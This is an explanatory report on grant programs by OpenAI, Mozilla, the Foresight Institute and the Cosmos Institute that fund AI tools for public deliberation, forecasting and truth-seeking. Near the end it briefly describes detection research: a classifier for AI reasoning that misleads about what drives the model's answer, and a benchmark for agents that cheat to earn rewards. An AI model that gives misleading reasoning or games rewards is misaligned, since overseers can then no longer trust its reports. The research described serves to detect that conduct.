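Most of the tools in the prize competitions help one person investigate a question, but a tool for public deliberation has to serve hundreds or thousands of people, who may want different things even when they agree on the facts. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit set aside $1 million for experiments in letting the public help write the rules for AI. In late 2025, the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the maker of the Firefox browser, promised $1 million for AI tools that strengthen democracy.

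Many of these tools are what *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) calls "collective dialogue systems". These systems let a large number of people write their opinions and respond to each other's at the same time, then combine the results. They fall somewhere between a survey, where people choose among answers someone else wrote, and a focus group, where people speak for themselves but only a few can take part.

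### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and reaches a decision by a transparent method. Applicants could choose from a list of questions about how AI systems should behave, or write their own. One question was when an AI assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice. Another was whom an image generator should depict when a user asks for "a CEO".

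The program covered only the behavior of AI models because OpenAI could change a model to follow a proposed policy and compare it with the original. This comparison would be valuable because people might support a rule that chatbots should be cautious about medical advice, then dislike the cautious answers.

OpenAI cared more about improving the process than about the specific answers. It let teams choose their own measures of success, such as participants' satisfaction or changes in polarization. Its reviewers considered whether a process could resist trolls and fake accounts, protect unpopular opinions and run online with many people.

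Letting each team choose its own measures makes the methods hard to compare. OpenAI could have asked two teams to put the same question to random halves of the same group. If the halves had produced opposite policies, the result would have depended more on the method than on what the public thought.

The applications came from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten teams with members from 12 countries, aiming for a mix of backgrounds and approaches. Each team received $100,000 and had to involve at least 500 people, so it had at most $200 per participant, including software and staff costs.

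| Team | Work described by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Case Law | Expert workshops on how AI should handle specific scenarios |
| Collective Dialogues | Policies that opposing political groups support |
| Deliberation at Scale | Deliberation sessions on AI policy |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Chatbot interviews about people's values |
| Energize.AI | Policies that polarized groups support |
| Generative Social Choice | A short list of statements representing a range of opinions |
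| Inclusive.AI | Comparison of voting methods |
| Rappler | Focus groups, online and in person, with speakers of Filipino languages |
| Recursive Public | Policies that polarized groups support |
| Ubuntu-AI | A platform that pays African creatives for contributing to machine learning |

### From opinions to a policy

The Collective Dialogues team started with a discussion among participants, then used a mix of AI drafting, expert selection and voting to produce guidelines. OpenAI reported that all the guidelines the team produced with Americans, including those on vaccine information, had over 72% support across Democrats, Independents and Republicans.

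As with Polis, winning over every group is harder than winning the same share of the vote overall. However, vague wording can produce high agreement even among people who usually disagree. For example, a clause that the policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise averaged 85% support. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what a chatbot should tell a parent who asks about a vaccine. A harder test would be to show participants several possible answers and ask which ones the policy allows. If Democrats and Republicans chose different answers, they would have agreed on little more than the wording.

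#### Interviews about values

Democratic Fine-Tuning asked people about their values. According to OpenAI, the project's chatbot gave participants scenarios and produced "value cards", which they could review and evaluate.

Suppose participants consider a student who asks a chatbot for help with an extreme diet. One participant wants the chatbot to refuse, because the student should talk to someone who can notice signs of illness. Another wants it to answer, because the student should understand the dangers. Their rules conflict, but both might support a card about helping the student get reliable advice and care. A developer could then *fine-tune* a model (train it further) to act on that value.

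The interviewer might also influence the answers. The DeliberationBench experiment found that a chatbot conversation can change people's political opinions, and someone might accept a well-written card because it sounds wiser than what they believe. One check would be to interview the same people a month later with a different model and see whether they get similar cards.

#### Counting strong opinions

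Inclusive.AI let participants spread voting tokens across many statements to show how strongly they felt about each. In an ordinary vote, everyone has the same influence regardless of how much they care.

Suppose seven people mildly support a limit on medical advice and three strongly oppose it. The supporters each spend two tokens on the question and the opponents each spend six. The limit wins an ordinary vote 7 to 3 but loses the token count 14 to 18.

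Under another system, called *quadratic voting*, the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so each additional vote costs more than the last. The limit now wins, because

7 × √2 ≈ 9.9 votes for, and 3 × √6 ≈ 7.3 votes against.

The ten people hold the same opinions in all three cases, so the choice of voting system determines the policy. OpenAI reported that people saw methods as fairer and more democratic when the methods showed how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say. That is a good reason to consider such methods, though people may like a voting system without realizing how often it would produce a different result.

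#### Representing several opinions

Generative Social Choice describes a method for groups that don't need a single answer. The method presents a few important positions, using mathematical theory to balance diversity against common ground.

Suppose 100 people discuss how much a chatbot should adapt to its users, and the organizers want five statements that represent them. Sixty people want a lot of personalization, 20 want a little and 20 want none. If the organizers pick the five most popular statements, all five may come from the group of 60. A fairer rule gives one statement to every 20 people who share an opinion. Under that rule, the large group gets three statements and each small group gets one.

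An AI system can apply this rule by writing a statement that appeals strongly to about 20 people, setting those people aside, and repeating this with the rest. It also has to predict how people would rate statements they have never seen, since nobody has time to rate every possible statement. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate those predictions are.

### What the teams learned

Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a good process should capture deeper values that are hard to change, but also be repeated often enough to detect real changes.

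Some of the movement may have been chance. If support for a policy is around 50% and two random samples of 500 people answer on different days, the results will often differ by several percentage points even if nobody changes their mind. The margin of error for the difference is about 6 points, or about 14 with samples of 100. Asking the same people twice would help separate real changes from differences between samples.

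Some participants were nervous about AI helping to write policy and wanted to know when and how teams used it. The Collective Dialogues team found that the public still saw the process as trustworthy when it combined AI with human steps, such as expert selection and a final vote. But the selection step gives the experts a lot of power, because a clause they reject may never reach the voters.

Two teams also found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. Participants may have said this because they didn't want to dismiss something they had just spent an hour on, and their confidence doesn't show that they wrote good policies.

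### What OpenAI did next

In January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape the company's models. The team would also work with grantees to pilot their prototypes.

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people in different countries. It compared their opinions with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed parts of the document in response. The survey went further than a prototype because it affected company policy. But OpenAI decided which changes to accept, and the survey collected individual opinions without the discussion that was central to the 2023 program.

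OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has since given far more money to other causes. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, 50 times the budget of Democratic Inputs. The priorities were community services, arts and culture, and local journalism, not public deliberation, though some of these groups may help people influence how their communities use AI.

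### Mozilla's Democracy x AI cohort

Mozilla wanted teams that had already built something. Its incubator is meant to help projects get from a prototype to a sustainable product. Many of OpenAI's grantees would have been at that stage when their funding ended.

According to Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025), ten projects get $50,000 each, and two of them will later get another $250,000 each. OpenAI gave its ten teams equal grants, whereas Mozilla is holding back half of its $1 million until it has seen the teams work. This is a sensible way to fund software that needs users, as long as the best projects can survive the first year on $50,000.

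Vota (2026), in *Apply Now*, lists three kinds of technology that Mozilla wanted:

- **Better information**, including tools for checking claims and finding consensus.
- **Institutional transparency**, including ways to track what governments do and let people take part in decisions.
- **Civic space**, including privacy tools for activists and ways to counter propaganda.

Deliberation was only part of the program. The Mozilla Foundation reports that 44% of applications were mainly about trust in institutions and holding them to account, 29% about reliable information, and 28% about civic space. These categories don't show how much of the money went to tools that help people reach agreement.

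#### Choosing ten projects

Applicants could submit a first proposal from 12 February to 16 March 2026, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). Mozilla planned to name finalists on 2 April, receive their full proposals by 15 April and announce its choices on 1 June. The criteria included the team's understanding of its problem and community, the project's potential impact, and whether the project could last. Mozilla also wanted a range of countries and methods. At least part of the code had to be open source, or the team had to promise to release it during the grant, according to a listing by STGM.

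Mozilla received 1,073 applications and had to assess about 63 a day between the first deadline and the planned announcement of finalists. Even at ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 179 hours. A short first stage was also easier on applicants, since fewer than one in a hundred would get a grant.

Mozilla Foundation found that the highest-scoring applications were tightly focused. Their teams understood a particular community and problem, often in a specific legislature or other institution. This is a good sign, because a tool built for one city council has an obvious first user. But software that fits one council's rules may need a lot of work before another council can use it.

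The most competitive areas included tools for participatory government, consensus-building and fact-checking. This may be because there are many good ideas and too little money, or because many teams are building similar products. In the second case, helping a council use an existing tool might do more good than paying for a new one.

#### Results so far

By October 2026, the cohort was about four months into its year of support. No results from the ten projects have turned up, and it would be early to expect evidence that any had improved a public decision. The two larger grants give Mozilla time to look for such evidence. It could ask each team to name one decision its tool should influence, then check a year later what the institution did.

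The results are hard to predict from the incubator's first cohort. Mozilla Foundation describes three of the cohort's four teams as working on pollution or the carbon footprint of software. The fourth, Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina, helps people without technical training test AI systems for bias, which is closer to the new cohort's subject but doesn't involve getting a large group to agree.

### Two reasons for paying

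OpenAI argued that no single person, company or country should dictate how AI behaves, and that the most powerful systems need strong public oversight. It described the grants as a step towards democratic control of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and eventually of superintelligence.

This connects the program to catastrophic risk, but OpenAI did not claim that the grants would make a catastrophe less likely. The questions it offered are also very different from the decisions that might cause one. A group of 500 people can discuss whether a chatbot should offer emotional support, but a decision about whether to stop training a dangerous model would require secret technical information and might have to be made within days. The experiments could still help if they led to a trusted process that people later adapted for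 such decisions.

A public vote to delay a dangerous model would restrain only the companies that agreed to obey it. Based on Forethought's argument about coordination, companies in a race might need a joint agreement.

In its announcement of the awards, Mozilla Foundation (2025) expressed concern about harms that had already begun, citing AI-generated propaganda, algorithms that amplify division, and governments and technology companies that avoid responsibility for the decline of democracy. "These aren't hypothetical risks," said its executive director, Nabiha Syed. Mozilla made no claim about human extinction or loss of control of AI.

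Mozilla's case is easier to support with evidence, since anyone can look for propaganda or study whether a council listens to its residents. It also depends less on predictions about AI, because someone who expected AI progress to stop could still want better public consultations.

The funders also seem to disagree about efficiency. OpenAI favored processes that could run online at a large scale, even if that meant losing some benefits of meeting in person. Mozilla Foundation says that "Democracy isn't meant to be optimized" and that disagreement and compromise are essential to it. In practice, the two views are compatible if AI does clerical work, such as sorting comments, and people still debate the issues. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) gives the example of Cambridge in the UK, where an AI tool cut the time needed to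 analyze consultation responses by about half.

### Who takes part?

Some of OpenAI's teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behaved. Suppose 60% of participants are optimists, compared with 40% of the population. If 80% of optimists and 40% of everyone else support a policy, the sample will show 64% support when the true figure is 56%.

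When optimists are overrepresented, organizers can give their answers less weight, provided they know how common optimism is in the population. Correcting for people who never take part is much harder, because weighting cannot reveal their opinions. Most of the ten teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with little access to digital technology.

Language is another barrier. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, found that speech recognition worked poorly in participants' languages, including Tagalog and Hiligaynon. Speech recognition has probably improved since 2023, but a team should test it on the people it wants to include. If the software transcribes only English speakers accurately, they will have more influence than other participants, even if no one intends it.

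A large number of participants does not make a consultation representative. More than 18,000 people took part in a 2024 consultation in Finland that used Polis, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. If only people who enjoy politics join, a random sample of 500 could give a more accurate picture of public opinion. Open participation is more useful for collecting ideas, because a single person can contribute a good one.

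Another question is which members of the public to ask. A rule about AI and children, for example, affects people who are too young for most surveys. For some questions, OpenAI suggested including more people from an affected minority or bringing in experts such as teachers and psychologists. This may improve the policy, but it makes it harder to claim that the result is simply what the public wants.

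### Can minority opinions get lost?

An AI system that reduces thousands of comments to a page has to leave almost everything out. If 20 people in a group of 500 say that a plan would make a building inaccessible to wheelchair users, a summary of the five most common themes will probably omit their objection, even though it may be the most important one in the consultation.

Some opinions may be lost before a discussion is summarized. Goldberg and colleagues explain that organizers of large discussions remove statements that are too similar, so that participants don't waste time and each statement gets enough votes. But "Children should not use this" and "Children should not use this without a parent" would lead to different policies, even though they look similar. The researchers also warn that moderators who remove hateful comments could censor legitimate subjects of debate.

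Participants can vote on only a small fraction of what others write. If 500 people each write one statement and vote on 30, the average statement gets 30 votes. A minority that makes up 5% of the group casts about 1.5 of those votes, so the software has to estimate what most members of that minority think.

Looking for proposals that every group supports prevents a majority from ignoring a minority that the software has identified as a group, but it doesn't protect people whose objection cuts across the groups. In each Collective Dialogues session, for example, a few people strongly opposed any limit on the questions an AI assistant could answer, and majority voting produced policies they strongly disagreed with.

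The Generative Social Choice approach can represent such people without letting them veto the policy, but it guarantees representation only to groups that are large enough. In the earlier example, a group needed 20 of the 100 participants to be guaranteed one of the five statements. A group of eight would have no guarantee unless the organizers published at least 13 statements. A longer list is fairer to small groups but harder for an official to read.

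A simple test would be to ask participants whether the summary fairly describes their opinion, then report the results separately for people with unusual views. Otherwise, a summary could score well on average by satisfying 90% of participants while misrepresenting the rest. The summary should also link to the original comments so that officials can check what people wrote.

The Cambridge figure shows that AI can save time, but testing accuracy would require someone to read the comments independently and compare the results. Funders should prioritize such tests. *Kann KI die Demokratie stärken?*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes a dataset of 98 AI projects that claim to help democracy and reports that there is hardly any empirical evidence for or against such claims.

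### Does anyone have to act on the result?

OpenAI said from the beginning that its experiments were not binding, "at least for now". It also warned of "participation washing", in which an organization asks for people's opinions to make a decision look legitimate without letting them influence it. OpenAI was vulnerable to this criticism itself, because it chose the teams, suggested the questions and could ignore the answers.

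OpenAI didn't promise to obey the results. One defense of that choice is that a prototype shouldn't control a product used by millions of people. Several teams had trouble recruiting a representative group, and participants' opinions changed from one day to the next. A promise to obey the results might have imposed the preferences of a few hundred unusually optimistic internet users on everyone else. OpenAI also required the teams to publish their reports and code, so other people can run the methods without its permission.

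That defense is convincing for a first experiment but weaker for later ones. Goldberg and colleagues say that collective dialogues are too often isolated experiments. The main expense is staff time, and institutions may lose interest after an election or a change of personnel. The researchers are sympathetic critics, since OpenAI thanked four of them in its 2023 call. They also cite evidence that participation increases people's satisfaction and engagement when it is part of a formal decision. If so, a funder that pays for a discussion unconnected to a decision may miss many of the benefits.

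Deliberation platforms can be given too much authority. HIIG describes two candidates in Colombia's parliamentary elections of March 2026 who would have delegated all their legislative decisions to an AI platform. Members of the Indigenous Zenú community had built it to collect opinions and find a consensus. Neither candidate won, so it is unknown how the platform would have handled an urgent bill that most of the community had never heard of.

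An institution could make a more limited promise before a deliberation begins. It could say which decision the result will inform and commit to answering each recommendation publicly within, say, 60 days. It could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to explain why. This would require little of the institution and would make participation washing much easier to spot. Mozilla could require such a promise from a council or ministry as a condition of its $250,000 grants for deliberation tools.

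## Small grants from the Foresight Institute and the Cosmos Institute

The Foresight Institute and the Cosmos Institute often pay for work at an earlier stage than Mozilla does, when one or two people have an idea for a prototype. Foresight, a nonprofit that supports ambitious science and technology, wants its grants to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Cosmos wants people to keep thinking for themselves. Even so, some of the projects they have funded are very similar.

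### Foresight's call

In 2025 the Foresight Institute issued four calls for AI safety projects, including one on automating research and forecasting. Foresight wanted open-source research assistants that read papers, suggest hypotheses, and design and run experiments, as well as forecasting systems that track developments in AI, regulation and biosecurity. It argued for automation on the grounds that people can't keep forecasts up to date for every important technology, let alone for how those technologies affect each other.

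Foresight also wanted tools for "past-casting", in which a model trained only on old data makes long-range forecasts of events that have since happened. The data has to predate the events because models are bad at ignoring information from their training. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers prompted models to act as if they hadn't seen the answers.

Grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000. The annual budget of $4.5–5.5 million also covers computer security, neurotechnology and safe interaction between multiple AIs. If the budget were split equally among the four areas, research and forecasting together would receive $1.1–1.4 million a year.

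Applicants to the Foresight Institute's grant program had to show how their work would help defend civilization and empower people, with particular attention to existential risk from advanced AI. The institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) lists reducing that risk as the first of five criteria. The others are concrete progress within one to three years, fit with the call, a capable team, and a chance of a very large benefit. The program excludes general alignment research and applications of AI in healthcare, education or business.

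In January 2025, the Foresight Institute promised that at least three technical advisers would assess every proposal that passed the first check, and that it would interview each of those applicants for 15 minutes. By May, it had dropped the minimum number of advisers and made the interview optional. This change is sensible for a $10,000 grant, because three advisers who each spend two hours at $100 an hour would cost $600, or 6% of the grant. The same review would cost 0.2% of a $300,000 grant.

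### What Foresight's grantees released

Foresight gives five examples of past projects in this area:

- a forecasting bot with research tools
- a test of whether debate between AI agents improves forecasts
- a sprint to automate parts of AI safety research
- autonomous research assistants
- software that estimates whether scientific findings will replicate

It names only two grantees, which makes most of these projects hard to trace.

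One grant recipient is Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus. According to the Foresight Institute's *Automating research and forecasting*, his project would produce an open-source bot that helps human forecasters and that other developers can build on. A free software package described on PyPI's *forecasting-tools* page closely matches this description and is probably the result.

The bot researches a question, makes several independent predictions, combines them and saves its reasoning. In one example in the documentation, it writes three research reports and makes five predictions from each. The package also contains separate research tools. Its developers say the tool that finds the most important factors in a question is useful and accurate "almost every time", while the one that calculates how often similar events have happened gives decent results about half the time. This is a problem for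 beginners who can't tell which results are good.

#### A quick test with a blind spot

The package lets developers test a bot without waiting for events to happen. It treats the Metaculus crowd's forecast as if it were the true probability. In simplified form, if the crowd's forecast is *c* and the bot's is *f*, the bot's expected penalty is

−[*c* ln *f* + (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *f*)].

The penalty is lowest when the bot's estimate matches the crowd's. If the crowd's estimate is 70%, a bot that also estimates 70% gets a penalty of 0.61, while a bot that estimates 90% gets 0.76, even if it has found evidence that the crowd missed.

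In the documentation's example, the simpler bot cost about three cents for two questions, so running the test on the recommended 100 questions would cost less than $2. The test should catch a badly broken bot, but developers who rely on it may tune a good one to match the crowd's forecasts. When Metaculus tuned a prompt this way, the new prompt did better than the original when compared with the crowd but worse in a live tournament, where it averaged 2.76 points per question against the original's 4.71.

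#### Who uses it?

About six months after the first release of *forecasting-tools*, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, listed 6,113 downloads in a month. The number of users may be far smaller, because automated reinstalls count as downloads. A bot that reinstalls the package every half hour would add 1,440 downloads a month, so four such bots could account for most of the total. Seven people or groups had copied the code to modify it.

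Metaculus provides better evidence that the package is used. It offers newcomers to its tournaments a simple template bot. The package includes a version of that bot, and the package's developers recommend starting with it. The package has therefore become a useful starting point for bot developers. There is less evidence that it has helped human forecasters, which was also part of the plan.

Its connection to existential risk is also hard to test. In an example question from the documentation, one bot gives human extinction before 2100 a 3% probability, and a customized version gives it 5%. Good scores on ordinary questions wouldn't show which estimate is more accurate.

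The other named grantee is Lovkush Agarwal of the University of Cambridge. His project aimed to automate at least one part of AI safety research, such as refining ideas or writing code, and to find out what stops researchers from using AI tools. No tool or paper from it has turned up. None has turned up from the projects on AI debate and replication either, though their results may have appeared under other names.

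### The Cosmos money and its three rounds

Cosmos and FIRE launched their truth-seeking grants on 16 May 2025. The $1 million pool includes computing credits from Prime Intellect, a platform for decentralized AI, but neither Cosmos nor FIRE has said how much of the pool was cash. The first applicants could expect a decision in about three weeks, compared with 8 to 12 weeks at Foresight.

| Round | Date | Truth-seeking projects |
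|---|---|---|
| First | Winners welcomed in August 2025 | 27 |
| Second | Applications due 31 August 2025 | 14 |
| Third | Applications due 26 July 2026 | 33 |
| **Total** | | **74** |

*Truth-seeking AI Accelerates* (Cosmos Institute, 2025) gives the dates for the first two rounds. The figure of 14 is an inference. The Cosmos Institute announced 24 winners in the second round for 20 projects, and six of those projects appear to belong to a separate general track.

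At the typical $1,000 to $10,000 each, 74 awards would total $74,000 to $740,000. Spending the full $1 million would require an average award of about $13,500. Some awards may have been larger, Prime Intellect's credits may have come on top of the grants, or Cosmos and FIRE may not have spent all the money.

### The case from free inquiry and autonomy

Brendan McCord of Cosmos, Greg Lukianoff of FIRE and the philosopher Philipp Koralus make the case for the program in Reason's *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (2025). They worry that AI could become a "shadow censor" if companies hide unpopular ideas through secret ranking rules or make chatbots avoid lawful subjects for fear of lawsuits. They also worry that, even without censorship, users might get so used to smooth, flattering answers that they stop asking questions.

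The Cosmos Institute gave a more general version of the argument in its 2026 call. People find the truth by testing each other's claims. If everyone instead accepts one confident answer from an AI, society will catch fewer mistakes, including the AI's own. Cosmos therefore funds tools that raise counterarguments and help people check evidence.

FIRE suggested building software around "Mill's Trident", the philosopher John Stuart Mill's defense of free speech, which covers three possibilities. If your opinion is wrong, a critic can correct it. If it is partly right, the critic may supply the missing part. If it is completely right, you still need to answer objections to understand why it is right.

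The argument from autonomy would apply even if AI never made mistakes. Cosmos compares AI with writing and printing, which took over memory and copying but left people to form their own judgments. With AI, people are tempted to hand over the judgment too. Someone who lets a chatbot choose their career may get excellent advice and still lose something important, because they have not decided for themselves how to live.

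#### How this differs from preventing a catastrophe

Foresight wants to prevent a disaster, while Cosmos worries about a gradual loss of human judgment that could happen even in a safe and prosperous world. They can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same tool. If a health minister accepts an AI's accurate warning without question and prevents a pandemic, Foresight would clearly count that as a success. Cosmos could welcome the result but worry about a minister who always deferred to the AI. A tool that questions the minister for an hour might be better for their judgment but too slow to help in an emergency.

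The Cosmos argument also depends less on forecasts about AI. People already ask chatbots for advice, so researchers can study excessive deference now. But it is harder to say when deference is excessive. Most patients, for example, are right to follow their doctors' advice without studying medicine.

In its 2026 call *II. Coordination and accountability*, the Foresight Institute suggests that human control may be worth keeping if it improves results, if giving it up would be irreversible, or if principles such as responsibility and legitimacy require it. Otherwise, insisting on control could waste the benefits of AI. Cosmos might accept much of this, since it opposes only excessive deference. The two institutes would probably disagree most about personal decisions that an AI makes better but that a person arguably ought to make anyway.

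Even when inquiry is free, more debate doesn't always bring people closer to the truth. A tool that supplies a counterargument to every claim could make a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, look open. Builders can reduce this risk by showing how strong the evidence is for each side, but then they have to make the kind of judgment that FIRE fears AI companies will abuse.

### What the Cosmos grantees built

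The Cosmos Institute had backed more than 100 projects by the time of its second truth-seeking round, and it describes six of them in detail. These are its own success stories, so they can't show how often a small grant succeeds.

Cheng-Wei Hu built Thought Refractor, a usable tool that turns text into flowcharts, timelines, concept maps and other diagrams, and has founded a startup based on it. Priori, which people can also use, finds the choices hidden in an AI's answer, such as its tone or the values it assumes, and lets the user adjust them. Neither project's description includes evidence that it helps users reason better.

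Brandon Duderstadt built a language model that tracks changes in word meaning, which led to a conference paper. He trained it on American English from 1990 to 2019 to predict both a document's text and its date. It can detect, for example, that "cell" came to refer more to phones than to biology. In 2026 he won a second grant for a model that traces how beliefs and phrases spread online.

Campus, a learning tool that adapts complex projects to the user's skill level, has the least certain outcome of the six. Its founder renamed it Whole Earth AI, wrote about what he had learned, and then started a company with a different focus. Cosmos doesn't say whether anyone still uses the tool. If the project failed, his public write-up may still help other builders avoid the same problems.

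#### Results from the second round

Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* reports on several projects from the second round. One of them, Consider, comes from a team at the University of Oxford and helps people discuss moral subjects they are afraid to raise with anyone else. The user states an opinion, the AI asks questions and helps summarize it, and the user chooses how disagreeable the AI should be. The user and the AI then argue for ten minutes, and the AI gives feedback afterward.

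The team discussed Consider with 16 experts in philosophy, psychology and other fields, and even they instinctively tried to beat the AI instead of reflecting on their own views. This is a useful finding for a small project because it suggests that an AI opponent may encourage the competitive habit it is supposed to weaken. But 16 experts are too few, and too different from most people, to show what the tool would do for others.

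Giovanni Maria Occhipinti's Whitebox Tools is meant to detect when an AI's written reasoning differs from what drives its answer. He gave a model prompts designed to produce misleading reasoning, had another AI label the results, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier was over 90% accurate, and a major AI conference accepted the paper for an oral presentation. But misleading reasoning that arises naturally may look different from the kind he induced, so the classifier needs testing on ordinary use. Occhipinti was looking for funders to continue the work.

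Rhea Karty's Replication Radar, from the general track, looks for fields of science whose results may not hold up, using warning signs such as small samples and groups of authors who mostly cite each other. It identified most of the papers involved in psychology's replication crisis using only data from before the crisis. Cosmos does not report how many sound papers the tool also flagged, which a journal editor would need to know before using it.

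### Did the purpose change what got funded?

Several projects on the two lists address the same problem. The Cosmos examples below come from different tracks.

| Subject | Foresight | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| AI debate | Tests whether debate makes forecasts more accurate | BotBicker, where AI models compete and people judge |
| Unreliable science | Estimates whether findings will replicate | Replication Radar |
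| AI in research | Autonomous research assistants | Benchcraft, which requires the scientist's judgment before offering the AI's |
| Forecasting | Open-source bot | A test of whether retrieved evidence improves AI forecasts |

Each funder's stated purpose seems to have affected what counts as success more than it affected the choice of technology. Both supported debates between AI models, but Foresight's grantee measured accuracy, while Cosmos's grantee BotBicker asks people which argument is better. The difference is clearest in tools for scientists, where Foresight supported assistants that do more of the research themselves and Cosmos supported Benchcraft, which deliberately makes the scientist think first.

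The programs' purposes also affected which subjects they funded. Only one of the 33 truth-seeking projects in Cosmos's third round is plainly about forecasting, which was half of Foresight's call. Cosmos has also funded lessons for students on using AI and a medical AI that asks about patients' values. Foresight's exclusions would probably have ruled out both.

The boundary is less clear for AI safety. The Cosmos Institute says some of its projects fall outside the field's dominant approaches, but others would fit within them. Its first cohort included a benchmark for AI agents that cheat to earn rewards and a tool for finding deceptive reasoning. Both funders list Fazl Barez of Oxford as a grantee.

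Foresight has also moved closer to Cosmos. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call open until 31 October 2026, includes "human empowerment" as an area but doesn't name forecasting. Elsewhere in the call, Foresight asks for AI tools that improve collective deliberation. Foresight credits a research map from the Institute for Decentralized AI, which a Cosmos fellow launched, according to Cosmos Institute's *New Decentralized AI Project and Philosophy x Entrepreneurship Series (Sept 2025)* (2025).

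Reducing existential risk is still one of Foresight's criteria, but it probably doesn't rule out much by itself, since it can justify funding forecasting bots one year and AI insurance the next. Applicants also know what each funder wants to hear, so they may justify similar projects differently. The two funders could test how much the purpose matters by removing the justifications from 50 proposals and asking both sets of reviewers to rank them.

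### What a small grant leaves out

A $10,000 grant for 90 days works out to about $40,000 a year, before software and computing costs. The grant can fund a prototype, especially if the builder has another income, but a serious user study could use up most of the money.

Suppose 50% of people can find the flaw in an argument unaided, and a builder hopes a tool will raise this to 60%. A study with an 80% chance of detecting that improvement needs about 390 people in each group. At $10 per participant, the study would cost $7,800. DeliberationBench had 4,088 participants and several funders.

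Some Cosmos grantees later find funding for evaluation. Priori's creator received a Cosmos fellowship and is now studying the tool's effects on autonomy with another grantee. Paul de Font-Reaulx, who worked on DeliberationBench, co-founded a nonprofit that evaluates AI. But only projects that already look promising are likely to get this later funding.

Maintenance is another problem, because a reasoning tool can get worse even if nobody changes it. Metaculus cites a test in which AI models' performance on true-or-false forecasting questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Small faults can also substantially lower a tool's score. One successful bot lost 80 points on one question because of a units error, and about 150 points by missing ten questions.

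Wilson's bot had the backing of Metaculus, which has received five grants totaling about $11.9 million from Open Philanthropy. A student who builds a browser extension in 90 days usually has no such organization behind them. Foresight now requires grantees to release their code, data and outputs so that other people can take over an abandoned project, though there may be no one who wants to.

Small grants make the most sense where a good test already exists. In one Metaculus survey, the time developers spent on a bot barely correlated with its score, and some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build. A funder can therefore give many people a few thousand dollars each and use a tournament to find the best bots. Builders of writing tools and AI debate partners have no such tournament, so each has to design and pay for a separate study.

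Cosmos could create a shared test for these tools. If it made 23 truth-seeking grants of $10,000 in its next round instead of 33, it would save $100,000. That would pay the participants in about 12 user studies, at $7,800 per study, which is enough to compare half of the funded projects with an ordinary chatbot.
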